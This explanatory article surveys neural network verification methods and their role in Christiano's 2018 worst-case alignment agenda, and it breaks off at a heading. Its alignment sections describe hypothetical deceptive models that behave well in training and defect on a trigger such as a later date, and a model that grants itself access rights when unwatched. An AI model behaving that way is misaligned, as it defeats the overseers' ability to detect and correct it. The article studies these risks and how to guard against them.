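# Neural network verification as a source of worst-case guarantees for AI alignment, and why alignment agendas set it aside

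## What a guarantee over all inputs means

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a neural network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. It extends formal verification, which engineers use to prove programs and circuits correct, to neural networks. In 2018 it entered AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wanted some assurance that a powerful model would never fail catastrophically, and he named verification as one of three ways to get it, along with adversarial training and transparency. Within two years, work on his agenda had moved to the other two. Other researchers still hoped for proof, and pursued it first through weaker substitutes and from 2023 through several programmes for provably safe AI, most of which prove things about a system's actions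 or products rather than about the network itself.

### Averages, tests and proofs

For verification, a neural network is a function that maps one list of numbers to another. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a chain of layers, f = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₁. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples. Although all of this arithmetic can be inspected, it is hard to know what the network will output for inputs that nobody has tried.

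Most claims about networks are averages. For example, a classifier might label 99 per cent of images from a certain distribution correctly. That figure doesn't show which images it gets wrong or how bad the errors are, and it doesn't apply if the images met in use come from a different distribution. If the network never fails on ten thousand test inputs, that result is exact, but it covers only those inputs. A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a set, including those the network has never been run on.

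No amount of testing can provide such a guarantee. The classic argument is in Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), which considers a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody could know in advance which ones would be used. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...". Users who treated the circuit as a black box could only test a sample of multiplications, so a convincing demonstration that it was correct had to draw on its internal structure.

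Neural networks make both parts of this harder. Liu and colleagues describe their input space as effectively infinite. Training also doesn't provide the remedy Dijkstra proposed for programs. In *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, he explained that he had stopped asking how to prove a given program correct and instead asked which program structures allow proofs without undue labour, so that programmers could use those structures. An ordinary trained network is a "given program" in the sense he wanted to avoid, because training adjusts its weights to reduce error, not to make a proof easier.

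### The verification problem

Before anyone can verify a network, someone has to write down what it must do. The statement has two parts: a set X of inputs that the guarantee will cover, and a set S of allowed outputs. The verification problem is to settle whether

for every x in X, f(x) is in S.

The sets X and S together form the *specification*. In the standard example, robustness, x₀ is a photograph that a classifier labels correctly, say as a stop sign, and X = {x : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε} contains every image that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel. The network picks the label with the highest score, so S contains the outputs in which "stop sign" scores above every other label. A proof shows that the network labels every image in X as a stop sign, but it does not cover a photograph of a different stop sign.

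Robustness is a convenient case because the same set S of allowed outputs applies to every input in X. Often the allowed outputs depend on the input, as they must for a system that answers questions. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) handles this with a satisfaction function g of the input and output, which is zero or positive when the output is desirable and negative otherwise. The problem is then to determine whether g(x, f(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X, which still requires someone to supply g.

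Aws Albarghouthi's textbook, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), has an example small enough to do by hand. Let f(x) = x, let X be the numbers within 0.1 of 1, and require an output of at least 1 for every input in X. This property is false because 0.99 is in X and its output is less than 1. Such an input is a *counterexample*, which anyone can check by running the function once. If the required output is lowered to 0.9, the property becomes true. No single run can establish this, but a bound can, since the smallest number in X is 0.9 and f leaves numbers unchanged. A bound or proof that establishes the property and that others can check is a *certificate*. For a real network, the bound has to hold through many layers of nonlinear units, and the verifiers that researchers built from 2017 onwards are programs for finding such a bound.

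A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a false property, and *complete* if, given enough time, it can determine whether any given property holds. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed by computing approximate limits instead of exact ones. Suppose that in the small example, such a verifier finds only that all outputs lie between 0.8 and 1.2. These limits are correct but loose. They are enough to certify "at least 0.7" but not "at least 0.9", so a sound verifier has to return "unknown" for the second property, even though it is true. An "unknown" is not evidence of a fault in the network, because the approximation may just have been too coarse.

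Authors define soundness and completeness slightly differently. For Liu and colleagues, soundness concerns only the answer "holds", so a verifier that reports a nonexistent violation is incomplete. They treat termination, the property of always finishing, as a separate matter. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* counts a spurious counterexample as a failure of soundness. The difference matters little for safety, which requires that the answer "holds" be trustworthy.

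A more practical worry is that the certificate covers a mathematical function, but computers round their arithmetic, so the network that runs is a slightly different function. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines this gap. It accepts that the usual sound methods correctly bound the network's full-precision value. But a deployed network may run at another precision, and some verifiers rely on solvers whose heuristics can themselves break soundness. A strict guarantee requires that the verified function and the running one be identical, or else a further argument about how much they can differ.

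### Amplification and distillation

Christiano hoped to attach guarantees of this kind to an alignment proposal for tasks that are too large for a person to judge, such as managing the security of a big computer network. People train models by demonstrating good answers or by grading the model's own, and neither method works on such tasks. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed letting the person use copies of the model as assistants. In the first step, *amplification*, the person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to the copies and assembles an answer from their responses. The trainers then fit the model to predict the whole team's answers, so that it can give them more quickly, which is called *distillation*. The improved model supplies the assistants for the next round. Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated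 Distillation and Amplification*, gives the example of a human personal assistant who has one copy find a time for the client's meetings, another order lunch and another balance the budget, and who makes better decisions with this help. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a human answering questions with access to a model M, so the scheme is to keep training M to imitate Amp(M). The *overseer* is the person or amplified team whose judgement the model learns from.

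If the person means well and the copies behave as the person would, one can hope that the team is safe too. The first of Cotra's further conditions is that distillation should robustly preserve alignment. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because it rewards closeness to the overseer's answers on questions drawn from a distribution. A model that matches the overseer on 999,999 questions in a million gets an almost perfect score whatever it does with the last one. The model also inherits only the team's answers, not the careful procedure that made them safe. Christiano and colleagues point out that the breakdown into subquestions is discarded after training, and that what the model learns will generally not mirror it. Any flaw that goes uncaught in one round becomes part of the overseer for the next.

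Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* begins with the mildest case of a rare flaw, in which a model misbehaves at random with the same small probability at every step. If all values of that probability are considered equally likely at the start (a uniform prior), and the model completes m training steps without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n steps of deployment is n/(m + n + 1). After a million clean training steps, the risk is about 1 per cent over ten thousand uses and about one half over a million. These risks are high when a single failure could be catastrophic, and widely used models run far more than ten thousand times.

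Even this calculation assumes that deployment looks exactly like training. Hubinger's harder case is a deceptive model, which behaves well during training in order to get through it and misbehaves when it detects some sign that training is over. If the training data includes a lot of web text, that sign could be the date. A model that misbehaves only on inputs dated after its training data ends could go through any number of training steps without a fault, and that record would give no information about how it behaves on later inputs.

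Not every application needs protection against this. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Average performance is enough there, because the developers keep collecting data and retraining, and a run of bad decisions does little harm before they correct it. His formal target is a total loss, compared with an aligned model, of order ρk√T over T decisions, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause and k is the delay before retraining catches up. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision shrinks towards zero. But the bound is useful only while ρk is small compared with everything at stake. It doesn't cover a system that could corrupt its own training process, or seize resources from people before anyone retrained it, and for such systems the single worst decision matters.

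### Acceptability

Christiano required a model to behave *acceptably* on every input, but to perform well only on average. Demanding the best possible answer on every input would be hopeless. He did not define acceptability outright, but *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes two conditions he set for any suitable notion of it. First, if a model always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average, that should be enough for people to be happy with it. Second, requiring the model to always behave acceptably should not make a hard training problem much harder.

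The first condition requires a standard strict enough to rule out every disaster, while the second requires one that a training procedure could meet, so it can't forbid all error. The resulting standard is roughly "never behaves catastrophically badly", which permits honest mistakes and even doing nothing of interest. Hubinger suggests that acceptability might include not deceiving people and being corrigible, meaning open to correction by them.

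Hubinger expects any safe system to include something like acceptability in its training reward. This gives an average-case assurance that holds only while deployment resembles training. A guarantee over all inputs is more ambitious. In the verification problem, X would have to contain every input the model could meet, and g would have to be negative exactly when the output is unacceptable.

### What a clean result shows

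In adversarial training, a second model, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the first behaves unacceptably, and the trainers then train the first model on whatever the adversary finds. Because the adversary targets weak spots, it is much more effective than random testing. If it finds no failures, the trainers know only that this adversary did not find one with the time and computing power it had. Dijkstra's objection to testing still applies, and it is strongest where the model's bad behaviour depends on a condition that is easy to recognise in an input but hard to produce.

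Transparency, also called interpretability, covers methods for understanding what a network computes internally. An overseer can use them to look for the mechanism behind a failure, possibly without ever finding the input that triggers it. For example, a mechanism that checks the date before choosing an answer would be suspicious even if the overseer did not know which date triggers the failure. A clean inspection means that the overseer has seen no bad mechanism. How much assurance this gives depends on the tools and on how well the overseer understands their output. According to Hubinger's post, it also depends heavily on whether the tools would work on a model that was trying to deceive them. The post sometimes says that the overseer "verifies" the model, as alignment writing often does, but the result is a judgement, which can justify high confidence but can still be wrong in a way that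 a proof cannot.

Verification, in the strict sense, is the search for a certificate. If a sound verifier produces one, no input in X can cause a failure. A cleverer adversary cannot find one later, and the guarantee holds whether or not anyone understands the network's internal mechanisms. But the certificate can be true and a disaster can still happen if X omits inputs that arrive in use or S allows a disastrous output. Verification also requires a mathematical definition, fixed in advance, of which outputs are acceptable for every input in X, whereas people who run an adversary or inspect a network can rely on a sense of what a bad outcome looks like and decide case by case.

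## 2017 to 2019: the first verifiers for neural networks

Before 2017, tools for proving properties of neural networks worked only on tiny ones, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. By 2019, a verifier had resolved nearly every robustness query it was run on for a network with more than 100,000 units. Researchers made this possible by finding better ways to bound a network's values and split a problem into cases, and then by training networks that needed less splitting.

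### A network with two hidden units

A very small network is enough to show the main techniques. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let the network compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

The claim to prove is that y ≤ 2.5 for every allowed input.

The method that needs the least computation is *interval bound propagation*, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for each unit from the limits of the previous layer. Here x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, so their sum is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and h₂ only when x₂ = −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. The method misses this because it treats each unit's range separately.

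A *linear relaxation* keeps some of it. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below its graph. Between z = −2 and z = 2, the line z/2 + 1 never falls below ReLU(z) and touches it at both ends. Using this line as the upper bound for both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. It is still above 2.5, because the line overestimates the ReLU everywhere except at its two ends.

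The remaining step is to split the problem. A ReLU bends only at zero, so once the sign of its input is known, it is an exact linear function: either it passes its input through (it is *active*) or it outputs zero (*inactive*). Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂, and then where necessary on the sign of x₁ − x₂, gives three cases:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂, which the intervals already limit to 2.
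- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, both units are active and y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

Every allowed input falls under at least one case, so y never exceeds 2, which is a stronger bound than the claim required. Only the side of the first split with h₁ active needed a second split, because the linear bound there is again 3 while h₂ is still relaxed.

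This procedure, called *branch and bound*, bounds the output, splits any case that the bound doesn't settle, and repeats. It is complete, because once every sign is fixed the network is linear and the bound can be exact. If the claim had been y ≤ 1.5, the second case would have produced a counterexample, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where y = 2. Branch and bound is still used in α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, which combines it with linear bounds.

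Splitting can produce a very large number of cases. Each unit whose sign the bounds don't determine can be active or inactive, so n such units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Good bounds reduce this number by ruling out many cases at once, as in the first case above, and by determining some signs before any splitting starts. Suppose the inputs in the example were limited to x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4. Both sums would then be at least 0.1, so both units would always be active, y would equal 2x₁, and no splitting would be needed. The difficulty of verifying a network therefore depends on the set of inputs as well as the number of units.

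### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of networks about ten times larger than any verified before. They tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because that size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, they replaced the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

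Earlier certification work on aircraft collision-avoidance systems included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues also wanted to rule out faulty advisories between the simulated points.

A verifier can instead search for an allowed input that gives a forbidden output. Apart from the ReLUs, all the constraints are linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, handles those well. It starts from trial values and repairs violated constraints one at a time until all of them hold or it can show that they cannot all hold. Reluplex extends this method to ReLUs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and temporarily allows values that don't match the function. It then repairs these mismatches like any other violation. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same ReLU five times. The bounds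 on the variables tighten during the search, and splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists and the property holds.

General-purpose solvers could handle few queries about these networks. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, two solvers solved none, two solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

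Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties that matter for flight. Two require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks to which they applied. Another requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower (the lowest score marks the best advisory). Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. It also timed out on a property that applied to a single network and covered a large input region.

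Some properties were false. One counterexample was an input for which a network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining. Another property failed in 35 networks because they are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, which can keep them from classifying a distant aircraft as harmless. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the specification needed correcting.

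These proofs cover only the advisories. Whether aircraft that follow them stay apart also depends on how the aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left to a future combination with other work. They also used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and although they checked the accumulated rounding error, they acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

Running time rose steeply with the size of the input region. For one input to one of the networks, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in any coordinate would alter the advisory. For changes of up to 0.1, it took about four hours.

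### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also gave a reason to expect such difficulties. For ReLU networks, deciding whether some allowed input leads to a given kind of output is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but a fast general method for finding one could also be used to quickly solve many other problems, such as scheduling and logic puzzles. Computer scientists generally expect that no such method exists.

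The proof shows how to build a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, known as 3-SAT, each of n clauses joins three statements with "or", as in "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not x" as 1 − x, and a clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ as

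1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1 and 0 if none is. The last layer adds up the clauses. The network can output n exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that could always quickly decide whether the output n is reachable would quickly solve every such puzzle.

A network also accepts the numbers between 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues added a small circuit to exclude them. Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that this circuit failed to exclude any of them. Their replacement computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The result then holds even for networks with a single layer of ReLUs and one output. Katz and colleagues repaired the circuit differently in an extended version of their paper.

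Sälzer and Lange also replaced the other half of the proof, which has to show that a solution is easy to check. They write down which ReLUs are active. Once that pattern is fixed, the rest is a linear program, a problem with only linear constraints, which computers can solve efficiently. The hard part is finding the right pattern, so if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the network.

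Because verification is NP-complete, no verifier can be fast on every network unless P = NP, which is generally thought to be false. The networks people actually build may still be easier to verify. How hard they are depends on how many ReLUs the bounds leave undecided, and the next verifiers made great progress by reducing that number.

### Mixed-integer encodings

Several groups wrote the verification problem as a *mixed-integer program*, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Industry has long used such programs for planning and scheduling, so fast commercial solvers already existed. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake made the approach 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an image that makes a network mislabel it (*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, 2017).

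Their encoding describes a unit h = ReLU(z), whose input z is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, with a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. The encoding is therefore exact, and the solver branches on the switches. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes a linear relaxation. In the two-neuron example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the last two constraints are h ≤ 2a and h ≤ z + 2 − 2a. Adding them gives 2h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ z/2 + 1, the bound used above.

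A unit needs no switch if the bounds already fix the sign of its input. Tjeng and colleagues therefore computed quick interval bounds first, then tighter, slower ones only for units whose sign was still undecided. The largest network they tested had 107,496 ReLUs and classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31 per cent of the test images. However, the network mislabelled 73 per cent of the unaltered images.

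They also obtained the first exact figures for robustness on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. With ε = 0.1, they found counterexamples for 4.38 per cent of the images on one network and certified that it was robust on all the others.

Exact figures made it possible to measure how many failures an attack misses. The usual strong attack, *projected gradient descent*, changes the image in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error. On that network it found failures for 4.11 per cent of the images and missed 27 vulnerable ones. On a network of the same design trained for ε = 0.4, it found failures for 39.22 per cent when the true figure was 48.98 per cent, so it missed nearly a thousand vulnerable images. *On the Effectiveness of Interval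 Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a single digit. After 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, the attack had found nothing that changed the label from "eight", but an exhaustive search found an altered image that the network classified as "two".

The speed of the exact method varied widely between networks, and size was a poor predictor of it. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks of identical design, with 4,804 ReLUs each, that differed only in how they were trained. For the network trained on adversarial examples found with an attack, the bounds left 546 ReLUs undecided on average, and the solver took 136 seconds per image. The network trained to keep a certified bound low had 121 undecided ReLUs and took 3.5 seconds. A third network, ten times larger, had 312 undecided ReLUs and took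 46 seconds.

### Training for a certificate

This second method, *certified training*, trains the network to minimise a loss that includes a verifier's bound. For each example, it computes an upper bound on the error anywhere in the allowed region and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. The bound overestimates the worst-case error, whereas adversarial training underestimates it by using only the bad inputs that an attack finds. If the bound gets low enough, no attack within the region can succeed.

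Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used the linear relaxation for this. Solving a full linear program for every image at every training step would have been far too slow. Every linear program has a companion problem, its *dual*, and any valid solution of the dual gives a correct bound for the original, though not necessarily the best one. Wong and Kolter found a dual solution that they could compute with a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. They also needed limits for every hidden unit, which remained slow to compute. Training a small MNIST network took five hours, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training.

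An ordinary network of the same design mislabelled 1.07 per cent of unaltered digits. Under attack with ε = 0.1 it mislabelled 82 per cent, and the relaxation could certify nothing about it. The network trained for certification mislabelled 1.80 per cent of unaltered digits, and Wong and Kolter proved that no attack with that ε could push the error above 5.82 per cent. Tjeng and colleagues later used their exact method to find that the true worst-case error was 4.38 per cent, so the relaxation's bound was only slightly too high.

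At about the same time, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) used a different method in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. They bounded how steeply the gap between two labels' scores could change anywhere in the allowed region. For a network with one hidden layer, finding this bound is similar to the hard problem of dividing a graph so as to cut as many of its edges as possible. They used the standard approximation for that problem, a *semidefinite relaxation*, which optimises over matrices and can be solved efficiently. Their network had 500 hidden units and mislabelled 4.2 per cent of unaltered digits, and they certified that no attack with ε = 0.1 could raise the error above 35 per cent. The strongest attack they tried raised it to about 16 per cent.

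The two groups also exchanged networks, and each method gave a useful bound only for the network trained with it. The semidefinite method certified an error of at most 35 per cent on its own network, but the linear method's bound for that network was 99 per cent. On a network trained with the linear method, the linear bound was 26 per cent and the semidefinite bound 93 per cent. Attacks succeeded on only 15 per cent of images for the first network and 22 per cent for the second, so both were fairly robust despite the high bounds. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) then introduced a tighter relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth, which gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it.

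In their first paper, Raghunathan and colleagues compared neural networks to ordinary software. Proving things about arbitrary programs is hopeless in general, but people can write programs that are suited to proof, and the researchers suggested that people can likewise train networks suited to it. Certified training thus comes close to Dijkstra's remedy for programs, at least for properties as simple as robustness.

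### Cheap bounds and the price in accuracy

Gowal and colleagues found that certified training often worked better with interval bounds, the loosest available, than with tighter ones. Interval bounds need only two matrix multiplications per layer. If the values entering a layer with weights W and constants b lie within a distance r of their midpoints μ, the values leaving it lie within |W|r of Wμ + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. In the two-neuron example, the inputs have midpoint 0 and distance 1, and the rule gives a distance of 2 for both sums, as before. The method then applies a ReLU to the two ends of each range.

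Because this takes so little compute, Gowal and colleagues could train bigger networks and try many more settings. One pass through the MNIST training data took 3.5 seconds for their small network, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. Their largest network for digits and small photographs had 230,000 hidden units. Training on the worst-case bound from the start was unstable, so they began with ε = 0 and gradually increased both ε and the weight given to the bound relative to accuracy on unaltered images.

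During training, the networks adapted so that the crude bounds became accurate. For an MNIST network tested at ε = 0.3, intervals alone proved that the error under attack was at most 8.21 per cent, and a mixed-integer solver lowered this bound only to 8.05 per cent. The best previous certified figure for that ε was 19.32 per cent. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the certified error fell from 78.22 to 67.96 per cent, but fewer than a third of the photographs had a certificate for the right label.

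The comparison by Tjeng and colleagues shows part of the reason. In their adversarially trained network, the bounds proved that 875 of the 4,804 ReLUs were inactive throughout the allowed region around a typical image, compared with 3,130 in the certified network of the same design. A ReLU that is inactive throughout the region doesn't loosen the bounds and needs no splitting. But it also contributes nothing to the output there, so the network has fewer active units with which to tell images apart.

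Certified training can also penalize a network because the verifier's bound is loose. The two-neuron network never exceeds 2, so it satisfies y ≤ 2.5, but intervals put its maximum at 4, and a training method that relies on them would treat this as a violation. One way to remove the violation is to multiply the output by 0.625, which lowers the interval bound to 2.5 but also lowers the real maximum to 1.25. If the original outputs were correct, the network is now wrong almost everywhere its output was not already zero, and the only gain is that a weak verifier can certify it.

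The results below are from Wong and Kolter and from Gowal and colleagues. The last column is a proved upper limit on the error under any attack of the stated size. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing, and the activity data are sensor readings of people moving.

| Data and size of change (ε) | Bound used in training | Error of an ordinary network, unaltered data | Error of the certified network, unaltered data | Certified limit on error under attack |
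|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Linear relaxation | 1.07% | 1.80% | 5.82% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Intervals | 0.65% | 1.06% | 2.23% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Linear relaxation | 9.36% | 21.73% | 34.53% |
| Human activity, 0.05 | Linear relaxation | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.90% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | Intervals | 48.84% | 84.04% | 93.87% |

On digits, the certified network's error rate was less than one percentage point above an ordinary network's, but the gap was much larger on harder data. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The permitted change was a single step of brightness on the usual scale of 256, which a person would hardly notice. The certified network mislabelled 84 per cent of unaltered photographs, compared with 49 per cent for an ordinary one, and had a certificate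 for only about 6 per cent. Although this was better than guessing, which would be right for 0.1 per cent, and nobody had previously certified anything on ImageNet for this kind of change, such a network would be of no practical use.

Even a perfect score would have covered only a narrow kind of attack, small changes to every pixel. Wong and Kolter note that researchers had fooled networks in other ways, using specially made glasses against face recognition and simple rotations against image classifiers.

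### Randomized smoothing

In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, which presents a method that does not examine the network's internals. It builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. To label an image x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and runs f on the noisy image. It repeats this many times and returns the label that f gives most often.

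Suppose that f gives the label "stop sign" with probability p, greater than one half, when noise is added to x. Moving x a short distance moves the cloud of noisy images only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one and p can't fall far. The fall is greatest if the boundary of the "stop sign" region is flat and lies at right angles to the direction of the move. In that case, a move of length d reduces the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as d is less than

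R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Therefore, "stop sign" remains the most frequent label within distance R of x, and g's answer can't change there. For example, with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. The argument doesn't depend on what is inside f, so it applies to networks of any size and design and requires no case splitting.

Cohen and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to ResNet-50, a standard network with about 25 million weights, on full-size ImageNet photographs. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, and 49 per cent were certified at radius 0.5. A year earlier, the interval method had certified about 6 per cent of much smaller images.

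The two figures measure different things, though. The radius R limits the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A full-size photograph has about 150,000 values. With a change of length 0.5, an attacker can alter every value by only about a third of one brightness step, or a single value by half its range. The interval method allowed every value to change by a full step at once. In a full-size photograph, that change would have a length of about 1.5, well outside the certified radius.

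The certificate is also a weaker kind of guarantee, because it depends on sampling. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower limit that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. The step from p to R is proved, but each image's certificate still has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit on p is only about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. More noise would increase the radius, but it also makes the photographs harder to recognise.

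Finally, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The underlying network f may still change its answer after a tiny alteration to the image, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use g, which means running f many times for every answer. Taking the most frequent answer is simple when the answers come from a fixed list of labels. It is much less clear what that would mean for a system that writes long answers or takes actions, because two noisy runs may rarely produce the same output.

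## 2018: verification joins the plan for safe amplification

In February 2018, Christiano wrote about worst-case guarantees to explain why he had hope that they were achievable for powerful models. At the time, researchers had proved properties only of small networks. His two examples of verification were Reluplex, which had verified aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs, and a certified digit classifier with 500 hidden units. He didn't work on any of the techniques he discussed, and he proposed no new ones.

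### Malign and benign failures

A powerful system could do irreversible damage quickly, even if it failed very rarely. Christiano thought the difficulty of ruling out such failures was one of the most likely reasons that *prosaic* alignment, the alignment of systems built with ordinary machine learning, might be impossible.

Christiano narrowed the task by separating two kinds of failure. In a *benign* failure, the system performs poorly in a situation it can't handle. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit it like a security hole in ordinary software. In a *malign* failure, the system stays competent but uses its abilities for a goal that nobody intended. For example, a model that manages a company's computers would fail benignly if it misread an unusual burst of traffic and shut down the mail server, but malignly if it detected that nobody was watching and began to grant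 itself access rights. Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures, which can be disastrous when the stakes are high, as human incompetence can, but don't systematically work against people. He thought malign failures, which do work against people systematically, were less likely and perhaps avoidable on every input.

The line between the two isn't always sharp. Christiano gives the example of a system that predicts what a person wants, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction is an honest mistake, but the search then directs all of the system's abilities towards something the person doesn't want. He hoped that training for corrigibility instead of optimal behaviour would sharpen the distinction, but called this hope highly speculative.

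The plan needs amplification because someone also has to recognise a malign failure. If the overseer is a team much more capable than the model in training, it could plausibly tell from an input and an output whether the output is catastrophic. The aim is then a model that never gives an output the overseer would judge catastrophic. Christiano thought that some of the earlier pessimism about reliability came from people imagining a model much smarter than its overseer.

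### Why search is not enough

An adversary searching for catastrophic outputs will probably miss some failures, however hard it searches. Christiano supposed, for illustration, that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year has about 2²⁵ seconds, so a year's search would find about two dozen failures, and a thousand times more computing power would add only ten. The world is many times more complex than any training procedure, so it will trigger failures that the adversary never found.

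Most of Christiano's remedies make the adversary's job easier. Transparency tools can direct the adversary to likely weak spots, and amplification can make it more capable. The trainers can also let it change some of the model's internal values directly instead of only choosing the input. They have to limit this power, because an adversary that can set those values without restriction can make any model fail. Ideally, the adversary could reproduce every failure that might arise naturally and cause few others.

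Transparency can also be used on its own. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans in a simulation to solve mathematical problems. Behavioural tests might show that the humans always solve the problems faithfully, but looking inside their heads would show that they do so only because they expect to die otherwise. He argued that a malign failure requires intelligence, and that training makes a model intelligent only in the parts used on the training data. The mechanism behind a malign failure should therefore already be active during training, where an overseer can look for it. But if the trainers repeatedly train away the failures they can see, they may be left with the ones they can't understand. He advised a team unsure of its methods to treat a single visible catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

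### Complexity and specification

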